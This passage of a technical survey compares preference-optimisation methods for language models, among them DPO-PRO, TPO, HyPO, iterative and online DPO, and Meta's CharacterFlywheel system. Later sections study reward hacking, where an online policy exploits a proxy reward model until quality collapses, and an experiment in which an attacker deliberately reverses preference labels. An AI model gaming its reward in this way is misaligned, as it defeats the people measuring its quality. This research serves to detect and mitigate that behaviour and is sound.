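The target is zero whenever $q$ is within $\tfrac12\sqrt{\rho/(1+\rho)}$ of an even split, which for a radius of 0.1 means any preference between 35% and 65%. A single human label gives a $q$ of 0 or 1, so the range has no width and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. To get any protection, developers need several votes per pair, a judge model that reports its confidence, or a reward model. They can also replace a label of 1 with 0.9, but at the same radius DPO-PRO then acts like conservative DPO with a flip rate of about 0.195 whenever the policy agrees with the label.

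### The DPO-PRO experiments

Kim and colleagues first trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. They took the true preference probabilities from a reward model and simulated noise by mixing in the opposite preference at a rate $\alpha$. The table gives the average reward of the generated answers.

| Average reward | No noise | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 877.0 | 729.1 | 400.4 |
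| Dr. DPO | 897.7 | 753.8 | 419.1 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 923.7 | 713.0 | 446.7 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 912.7 | 695.0 | 499.6 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 781.3 | 656.3 | 499.4 |

The paper claims that DPO-PRO performs best on reward-based measures at every noise level, but in its table both DPO and Dr. DPO did better at $\alpha=0.3$. With the largest radius, DPO-PRO also scored about 96 points lower than DPO when there was no noise. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Dr. DPO had the best win rate at the two lower noise levels, and DPO-PRO had the best at the highest level.

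At $\alpha=0.6$, most of the preference signal points the wrong way. A 90% preference for A becomes a 42% preference, and every probability in the data ends up between 40% and 60%. With a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO's target margin is then zero for all pairs, so its best policy is the unchanged reference model. The large gain, from about 400 to 499, therefore comes from not learning from misleading data. This is useful, but a developer who knew the labels were this bad would not train on them.

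The comparison may also understate Dr. DPO's performance, because all runs used a batch size of 2. Dr. DPO weights each pair relative to the others in its batch, so with a batch of one it is identical to DPO. If the weights were calculated over batches of two, each pair was compared with only one other.

The other experiment concerned a phone service that gives health advice to mothers, run by ARMMAN, a nonprofit organisation in India. Its staff can make only a limited number of live calls each week. A language model receives an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" and writes a reward function, which a planning algorithm uses to allocate the calls. Kim and colleagues collected 9,500 pairs of reward functions for 190 instructions. They asked a judge model ten times per pair which function led to the better outcome, and used the votes to estimate $q$. They then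 trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a radius of 0.1 and compared its reward functions with those in the training data.

| Win rate (%) | No noise | $\alpha=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DPO-PRO | 35.3 | 63.9 |

Plain DPO ranked first by a clear margin without added noise but last with it. However, DPO-PRO's win rate rose by almost 29 points when noise was added, and Dr. DPO's rose by 15. Neither method's theory predicts that noise should help, so the ranking may not hold up if the experiment is repeated.

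In sample outputs for an instruction to prefer young and elderly beneficiaries, the DPO model trained on noisy data also added a bonus for low income. The more cautious DPO-PRO model left income out, although it too rewarded low education, which was not part of the instruction.

### TPO combines three sources of shift

The latest of these methods, TPO, dates from October 2026. Jian and Yang separate changes in the mix of groups, in the wording of prompts and in preferences, and give each its own radius. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

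$$\min_\theta\max_\omega\sum_g\frac{\omega_g}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\max_{\delta}\Big[\ell(m_i)+\rho_S\max(0,m_i)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\Big]$$

where group $g$ has $n_g$ pairs and $\delta$ is a small change to the vectors that represent the prompt. The margin $m_i$ is the one after that change, and $\gamma$ makes large changes costly.

Training repeats three steps. It first changes the prompt vectors slightly, within a radius $\rho_X$, in the direction that raises the loss. It then shifts weight to the groups with the highest loss, as in Group Robust Preference Optimization, but keeps the weights within a total variation distance $\rho_\omega$ of the original mix. Finally, it updates the policy on the altered prompts and reweighted groups.

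The term with $\rho_S$ allows for a share $\rho_S$ of reversed labels in the worst case. For positive margins, it has the same effect as conservative DPO with a flip rate of $\rho_S$, so the target margin is finite. For negative margins, the term vanishes and the pair keeps its full DPO weight. A reversed label at a margin of −3 therefore has a weight of 0.953, compared with 0.853 under conservative DPO.

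Jian and Yang tested the method on short emotional texts. They sorted the pairs into six clusters, then changed the clusters' shares of the data from uneven (3% to 40%) to equal. They also replaced words in prompts with synonyms and moved the preference from mostly fear to mostly anger. The table gives the share of pairs that Llama-3.2-1B ranked correctly, averaged over three random seeds. "Group weights only" is TPO without its other two parts. Jian and Yang treat this version as equivalent to Group Robust Preference Optimization.

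| Accuracy (%) | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.8 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| WDPO | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| Group weights only | 89.0 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| TPO | 90.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 88.3 |

Dr. DPO came last in every column, as expected if ignoring high-loss pairs does not help with shift. WDPO was no better than DPO in any column, although it was designed to handle shift. On a smaller Qwen model, WDPO showed the usual trade-off, scoring lower than DPO without shift (84.9% vs. 86.9%) and higher with all three shifts (84.2% vs. 82.6%).

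TPO led on both models, but on Llama its advantage over DPO was larger without shift (1.8 points) than with all three shifts (0.9). That looks more like a general improvement than protection against shift. Using group weights alone barely changed the worst group's accuracy. After the group mix changed, it was 83.4% for both that variant and DPO. An algorithm produced the clusters, so they may not correspond to real differences in what people want.

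The same paper tests deliberate mislabelling, using only TPO's preference term. When an attacker reversed labels at random, rDPO was best, as its theory predicts. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the clearest difference in reward, Dr. DPO did well at low rates of attack and TPO was best at high rates.

### Added computation and settings

All these methods use a fixed data set and generate no text during policy training. They differ in which of the other conditions for a simple method they meet.

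| Method | Extra work in each step | Extra information | Main new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | One line of code | None | $\beta'$ |
| KLDPO | Weights from the losses | None | $\tau$ |
| WDPO | Gradient with respect to the input, differentiated again | None | $\rho$ |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Update of the group weights | Group of each pair | Step size |
| DPO-PRO | One formula per pair | Preference probabilities | $\rho$ |
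| TPO | Search for harmful prompt changes, update of the group weights | Group of each pair | Three radii, $\gamma$, two step sizes, number of search steps |

Dr. DPO, KLDPO and DPO-PRO add almost no computation, though DPO-PRO may need a judge or reward model to produce its probabilities at an earlier stage. Group Robust Preference Optimization and TPO replace the single minimisation with alternating updates. On UltraFeedback, with a 1-billion-parameter model and two H100 processors, Jian and Yang found that the group weights added 3.5 minutes to DPO's training time. Adding the prompt search raised the increase to 13.8 minutes, and adding the preference term raised it to 14.9. TPO falls far short of meeting the condition on new settings.

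### Choosing a radius without data from the new setting

The right radius depends on a future shift, which ordinary validation cannot measure because data from the old setting favor policies that fit that setting. Jian and Yang nevertheless chose TPO's radii by average accuracy on unshifted data. The largest group radius they tried was 0.2, but the change in cluster sizes they tested amounts to a total variation distance of 0.32, so the test lay outside the set of shifts TPO was trained to handle. They found that the group radius made little difference and that too large a preference radius reduced accuracy.

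The approximation behind WDPO assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size. In statistical theory, such a radius suits the gap between a random sample and the population it came from, which narrows as the data grow. It is not designed for a difference between labellers in one country and users in another, because more data from the same labellers would not reduce that difference.

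DPO-PRO's radius has a similar interpretation when $q$ is an average of $k$ independent votes. The standard error of $q$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/k}$, so a radius of $1/k$ lets the preference move by up to one standard error. The public-health experiment had ten votes per pair and a radius of 0.1, which matches this rule. This radius covers random variation in the judge's answers but not a consistent bias, which all ten votes would share.

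When the mix of users may change, a developer can sometimes set the radius from a forecast. If a group makes up 5% of the training data and might become 20% of the users, the total variation radius has to be at least 0.15. Without a forecast, a developer who knows the groups can leave out each one in turn, train on the rest with several radii, and keep the radius that works best on the groups left out. This multiplies the number of training runs, and it helps only if new users differ from old ones roughly as the known groups differ from one another.

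## To 2026: training on fixed data compared with training on fresh samples

A worst-case loss can reweight the pairs in a data set or alter them slightly, but it adds no judgments about answers that nobody has compared. Online methods try to supply these judgments by generating answers from the current policy during training and, in most cases, scoring them. They require more computation than DPO, and the main theoretical argument for using them anyway concerns coverage.

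### Correct rewards for the answers in the data

Earlier examples showed that DPO's loss can reach its minimum while the model assigns most of its probability to an answer that nobody has judged. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can happen even when the true reward is bounded and the implicit reward is almost exactly right for every answer in the data.

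Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between answers A and B and never gives answer C. If A's true reward is 0.2 higher than B's and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 88% and B 12%. Now suppose a policy's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.1 too low. The difference between them is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the implicit reward is beta times a log-ratio, so an error of −0.1 divides both probabilities by $e$. A gets 32%, B gets 4%, and the remaining 63% goes to C. If the implicit rewards were only 0.01 too low, C would still get about 10%.

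The RLHF objective rules out this policy because its KL penalty would be infinite. As with the earlier examples, the proof does not show that DPO training would find such a policy.

For reference models that give every answer some probability, Song and colleagues measure coverage with a number $C$, the largest value that the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ can take for any policy $\pi$. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's answers, DPO's policy falls short of the optimum by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Because $\pi$ could be a policy that always gives the same answer, the reference model must give each possible answer a probability of at least $1/C$. There are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so $C$ is at least that large, and the bound has no practical value without further assumptions.

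RLHF has a bound of the same form, but $C$ only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This divergence is limited if the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The best policy must do at least as well as the reference model, which pays no penalty, and its average reward can be at most $2R$ higher. Hence

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le 2R$$

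With $R=1$ and a beta of 0.1, the divergence is at most 20, which is still a loose limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can allow exponentially large probability ratios, so they have to assume that $C$ is moderate.

They also assume bounded scores for RLHF but not for DPO. If a reward model could give C an unlimited score, RLHF would have no such guarantee either. The assumption is reasonable because PPO implementations usually clip or normalise rewards, but part of RLHF's advantage therefore comes from the reward model rather than the fresh samples. Training on fixed data does not always require such strong coverage, because the guarantee for chi-squared preference optimization requires the data to cover only one good policy well.

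### Learning about answers outside the data

A language model shares its parameters across answers, so comparing two of them can reveal something about a third. Song and colleagues give an example in which each answer has two features. The first answer has the features (1, 0), the second (½, ½) and the third (0, 1). Let the reward be 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, so the answers have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these two coefficients in the opposite order, which would make the third answer the worst.)

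The data contain only the first two answers. With enough labels, DPO learns that the second is better by 4.5. This implies that the second feature is worth 9 more than the first, so the third answer must be better still. With a uniform reference model and a beta of 1, the optimal policy gives the third answer a probability of 98.9%, and both answers in the data lose probability.

Song and colleagues tested this with 100 answers, 16 features and preference pairs drawn from only 50 of the answers. Both DPO and an online method made the best answer more likely, although it was not in the data, and made the preferred answers in the data less likely. In a second test, each of 500 answers had its own parameter and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although it had no information about which of those answers were good. Real language models lie between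 these extremes, so a gap in the data may or may not matter.

### Adding fresh samples without labels

Song and colleagues propose a compromise called hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO, which adds the ordinary KL penalty to DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

HyPO keeps the preference pairs fixed, but the policy generates new answers at every step for the KL term. Nobody has to score these answers. Unlike the samples for the forward KL penalty, they cannot be prepared in advance, because HyPO's penalty depends on the current policy's answers. Since gradients cannot pass through the sampling step, HyPO uses a technique from reinforcement learning: it multiplies the gradient of each answer's log probability by the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under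 the reference model.

On TL;DR summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the human-written ones 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence, 49 compared with 69 for DPO. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rates were 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO, but the standard deviation across three seeds was about 2.5 points for each method, so this gain is less certain.

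The results were weaker on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. HyPO scored 8.09 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.75, but the model had scored 8.10 before either kind of training. HyPO beat both on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-corrected win rate of 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model.

HyPO's win rate on TL;DR was still below the win rate reported for PPO in earlier work. Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function may generalise better, a benefit their coverage theory does not capture.

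### Why RLHF can do better with the same labels

By the middle of 2024, several direct comparisons had favoured online training, as Song and colleagues summarise. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO and argued that PPO excludes some undesirable policies that DPO's loss permits. Tang and colleagues repeatedly found that online methods did better, tested several explanations, and concluded that sampling from the current policy was indispensable. Tajwar and colleagues studied the data, the loss and the sampling separately. They recommended combining online training with a contrastive loss, which, like DPO's, raises the probability of one answer relative to another. On this view, much of DPO's disadvantage comes from its fixed data rather than its loss.

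These results are puzzling because RLHF and DPO can start from the same labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model trained on those labels cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the labels do. Generating new answers adds no such information either.

They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward. The result holds regardless of the amount of data or its coverage, but it assumes perfect optimisation and a policy class that contains the optimum. It is compatible with the coverage argument, in which RLHF has a bounded reward model and DPO has an unbounded implicit reward.

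A related theorem concerns SPIN, a method that treats human demonstrations as preferred answers and the policy's own samples as rejected ones. In a version with a linear loss, the samples contribute nothing on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

The average update is then the same as in SFT. Fresh samples can help only if something distinguishes them from one another, such as a reward or, in HyPO, the log-ratio to the reference model.

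To find out where the equivalence fails, Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments on TL;DR. They used DPO's loss for both offline and online training, so the optimiser could not account for any difference. They report evidence that none of three explanations fully explains the gap: that online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model, that fresh samples make optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data than a policy can.

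The best-supported explanation was a *generation-verification gap*, which exists when recognising a good answer is simpler than writing one. For example, a few rules are enough to check a completed sudoku, but solving one can be difficult. RLHF first looks for a simple rule that explains the labels, then for a policy that does well by that rule, so it searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO searches among all the policies the network can represent, many of which may fit the labels by accident.

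The earlier experiment on finding routes through a network complicates this explanation, because a DPO policy learned to recognise correct routes without a separate reward model but could not write any. Online training might help a policy that can recognise correct answers learn to write them, but only if it sometimes samples one.

### A case where online training made the policy worse

Fresh samples also let a policy find answers that its reward model scores too highly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with online methods on TL;DR, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A much larger "gold" reward model replaced human labellers and also evaluated the results. The online methods used a 1-billion-parameter "proxy" reward model trained on about 116,000 labelled pairs.

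Their plain online method was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. It needs no value network because it computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the average reward for eight answers to the same prompt.

| Win rate against human-written summaries (%) | End of training | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 55.8 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 62.1 |

At its peak, Dr.GRPO did better than DPO, but it then fell almost to the SFT model's 15.7%. The proxy reward kept rising during this decline. As the policy moved away from the SFT model, the proxy's accuracy in ranking the policy's own answers fell towards 50%. The coverage problem had moved from the policy to the reward model, whose training data did not include the kinds of answer the policy now produced.

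SignCert-PO, the method of Ono and colleagues, reduces the influence of answers whose advantage might have the wrong sign. The final layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of features. Let $A_j$ be the advantage of answer $j$, $h_j$ its features and $\bar h$ the average features of the group. The smallest change to the final layer's weights that would flip the sign of the advantage has size

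$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by $1-\kappa/\Delta_j$, where $\kappa$ is the size of the error to guard against. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.1 and two answers have features at a distance of 2 from the average. If the first answer has an advantage of 0.5, its $\Delta_j$ is $0.5/2 = 0.25$ and its factor is 0.6. If the second has an advantage of 0.1, its $\Delta_j$ is $0.1/2 = 0.05$ and its factor is −1, which reverses the update. Calculating these factors adds almost no time to a training step.

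Retraining the reward model during the run to suit the policy's current answers also raised Dr.GRPO's final win rate, from 21.0% to 57.6% in a single run, and combining this with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%.

The size of the collapse depended on the model and the task. On the same task, Dr.GRPO ended at 63.6% with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and at 66.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it did worse than the SFT model for both Qwen models tested. Ono and colleagues made the comparison with DPO only on the smallest Pythia model and did not report how DPO's results varied between seeds. They also chose each method's settings by the gold win rate, which developers do not have in practice.

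### From DPO to PPO

Developers can adopt only some parts of online training. *DPO in rounds*, often called iterative DPO, alternates between running ordinary DPO and collecting new pairs from the resulting policy. *Online DPO* generates and labels new pairs throughout training. The table compares these options on the five conditions for a simple method.

| Method | Answers | Judgments | Conditions it gives up |
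|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed data set | Existing labels | None |
| HyPO | Fixed pairs, plus new samples for the KL term | Existing labels | No generation, low cost; ordinary gradient descent in part |
| DPO in rounds | New pairs between rounds | People or a reward model | Fixed data, low cost; no second network if a reward model labels the pairs |
| Online DPO | New pairs during training | Usually a reward model | Fixed data, no generation, no second network, low cost |
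| GRPO | New groups of answers during training | Usually a reward model | All five |
| PPO | New answers during training | A reward model, with a value network to assign credit | All five |

Running DPO in rounds is the smallest step that can add judgments about new kinds of answers. Each round is still supervised training on a fixed data set, and a developer can inspect the new pairs before using them. If people label these pairs, their labels also add information that the original data did not contain. If a reward model labels them, its mistakes can accumulate, which may explain why iterative DPO did badly in the earlier test with 45% of labels reversed.

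Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but few of its practical advantages. It still doesn't need a value network, but GRPO doesn't either, so the two differ mainly in their loss.

### What happens over many rounds

Training in rounds creates a feedback loop, because each policy influences the data for the next. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues analyse this loop for IPO, whose closed-form solution makes the mathematics manageable. Two settings describe the loop. A share $\lambda$ of the answers in each round comes from the current policy $\pi_t$ and the rest from a fixed source. A second setting, $\alpha$, determines how far the reference model follows the policy, from 0 (the original reference model) to 1 (the previous round's policy). The next policy is

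$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\Big(\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu_t)}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $p^*(y\succ\mu_t)$ is the answer's average win rate against that round's answers.

Refreshing the reference model can make a moderate preference extreme. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, the original reference model is uniform, and $\tau$ is 1. A's average win rate is always 0.3 higher than B's, whatever mix of answers they are compared against. With a fixed reference model, the policy gives A a probability of 57% after the first round and stays there. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference model, every round adds 0.3 to A's log-odds. A's probability reaches 95% after 10 rounds and 99.8% after 20. With $\alpha=0.9$, A's probability levels off at 95%.

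Chen and colleagues prove that this happens more generally when preferences rank answers consistently and each answer's advantage over those below it never shrinks as the gap in rank grows. With $\alpha=1$, the policy converges to always giving the top answer. With a smaller $\alpha$, some variety remains, but the policy can still become very concentrated if $\lambda/\big(\tau(1-\alpha)\big)$ is large. Fresh samples then cover fewer kinds of answer over time, so the loop can undo the benefit it was meant to provide.

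Cyclic preferences can prevent the process from settling at all. Let three answers beat one another in a circle, each with a probability of $\tfrac12+a$. With a uniform reference model, the balanced policy is unstable if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1$$

Suppose $a=0.3$, $\tau=0.1$ and the original reference model is kept. If all the answers come from the current policy, the left side is 3, and the policy keeps shifting from one answer to the next. If half come from the fixed source, the left side falls to 0.75 and the condition for instability no longer holds.

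They also prove that the policy converges for any preferences if $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $1/\tau$ are small enough. This gives developers a reason to keep some old data and an old reference model, and to update the policy gently.

Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour for DPO, but in simulations rather than in trained language models. They simulated up to 3,000 rounds on tables of preferences among four answers. They built each table from human ratings by comparing each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which makes cycles more likely than if people had judged the answers as a whole. Few real projects would run enough rounds to reach these limits, although the two-answer example shows substantial concentration after ten rounds.

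### DPO in a production system

Meta used both offline and online DPO in a system for customised chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of this system, eight of them released after its public launch in July 2024. Each version started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and went through SFT, DPO on a fixed data set, and then online reinforcement learning. Conversations from each released version supplied data for the next.

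Their results show that preference data can become outdated within a month. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of preferences in September's data, but only 57.2% in October's. On pairs from live conversations with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Adding October's data to the training set raised the two October accuracies to 72.1% and 64.4%.

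Fresh prompts also helped. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the model and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a test with real users, the model trained on newer prompts had 1.6% higher "engagement breadth" and 10.6% higher "engagement depth" than the other. Breadth measures how regularly users were active during the test, and depth measures how much the active users used the product.

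The online stage first used online DPO, then switched to GRPO after a test in which GRPO's loss gave 1.52% more engagement breadth with the same starting model and training data. Nie and colleagues think GRPO did better because it uses the reward scores of all the sampled answers. They give no confidence interval for the gain, and engagement does not measure whether answers are accurate or good for users. The gain was about the same size as the one from using newer prompts, which fits their view that other design choices can matter more than the loss.

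Online training also caused at least one failure. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time when scored by the reward model trained on user conversations, but 43.7% of the time when scored by a second reward model trained on internal conversations. With real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning of over-optimisation.

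The recipe kept an offline DPO stage for a narrower purpose. This stage used a small set of preference pairs for safety, image generation and general skills, and Nie and colleagues describe it as a "small patch for urgent safety and style fixes". Developers can add such pairs without redesigning the reward or the online training. As with Llama 3, the team left the end-of-answer marker out of the DPO loss, in this case to help stop the model from repeating itself endlessly. As in Tulu 3, DPO prepares the policy for online training rather than replacing it.
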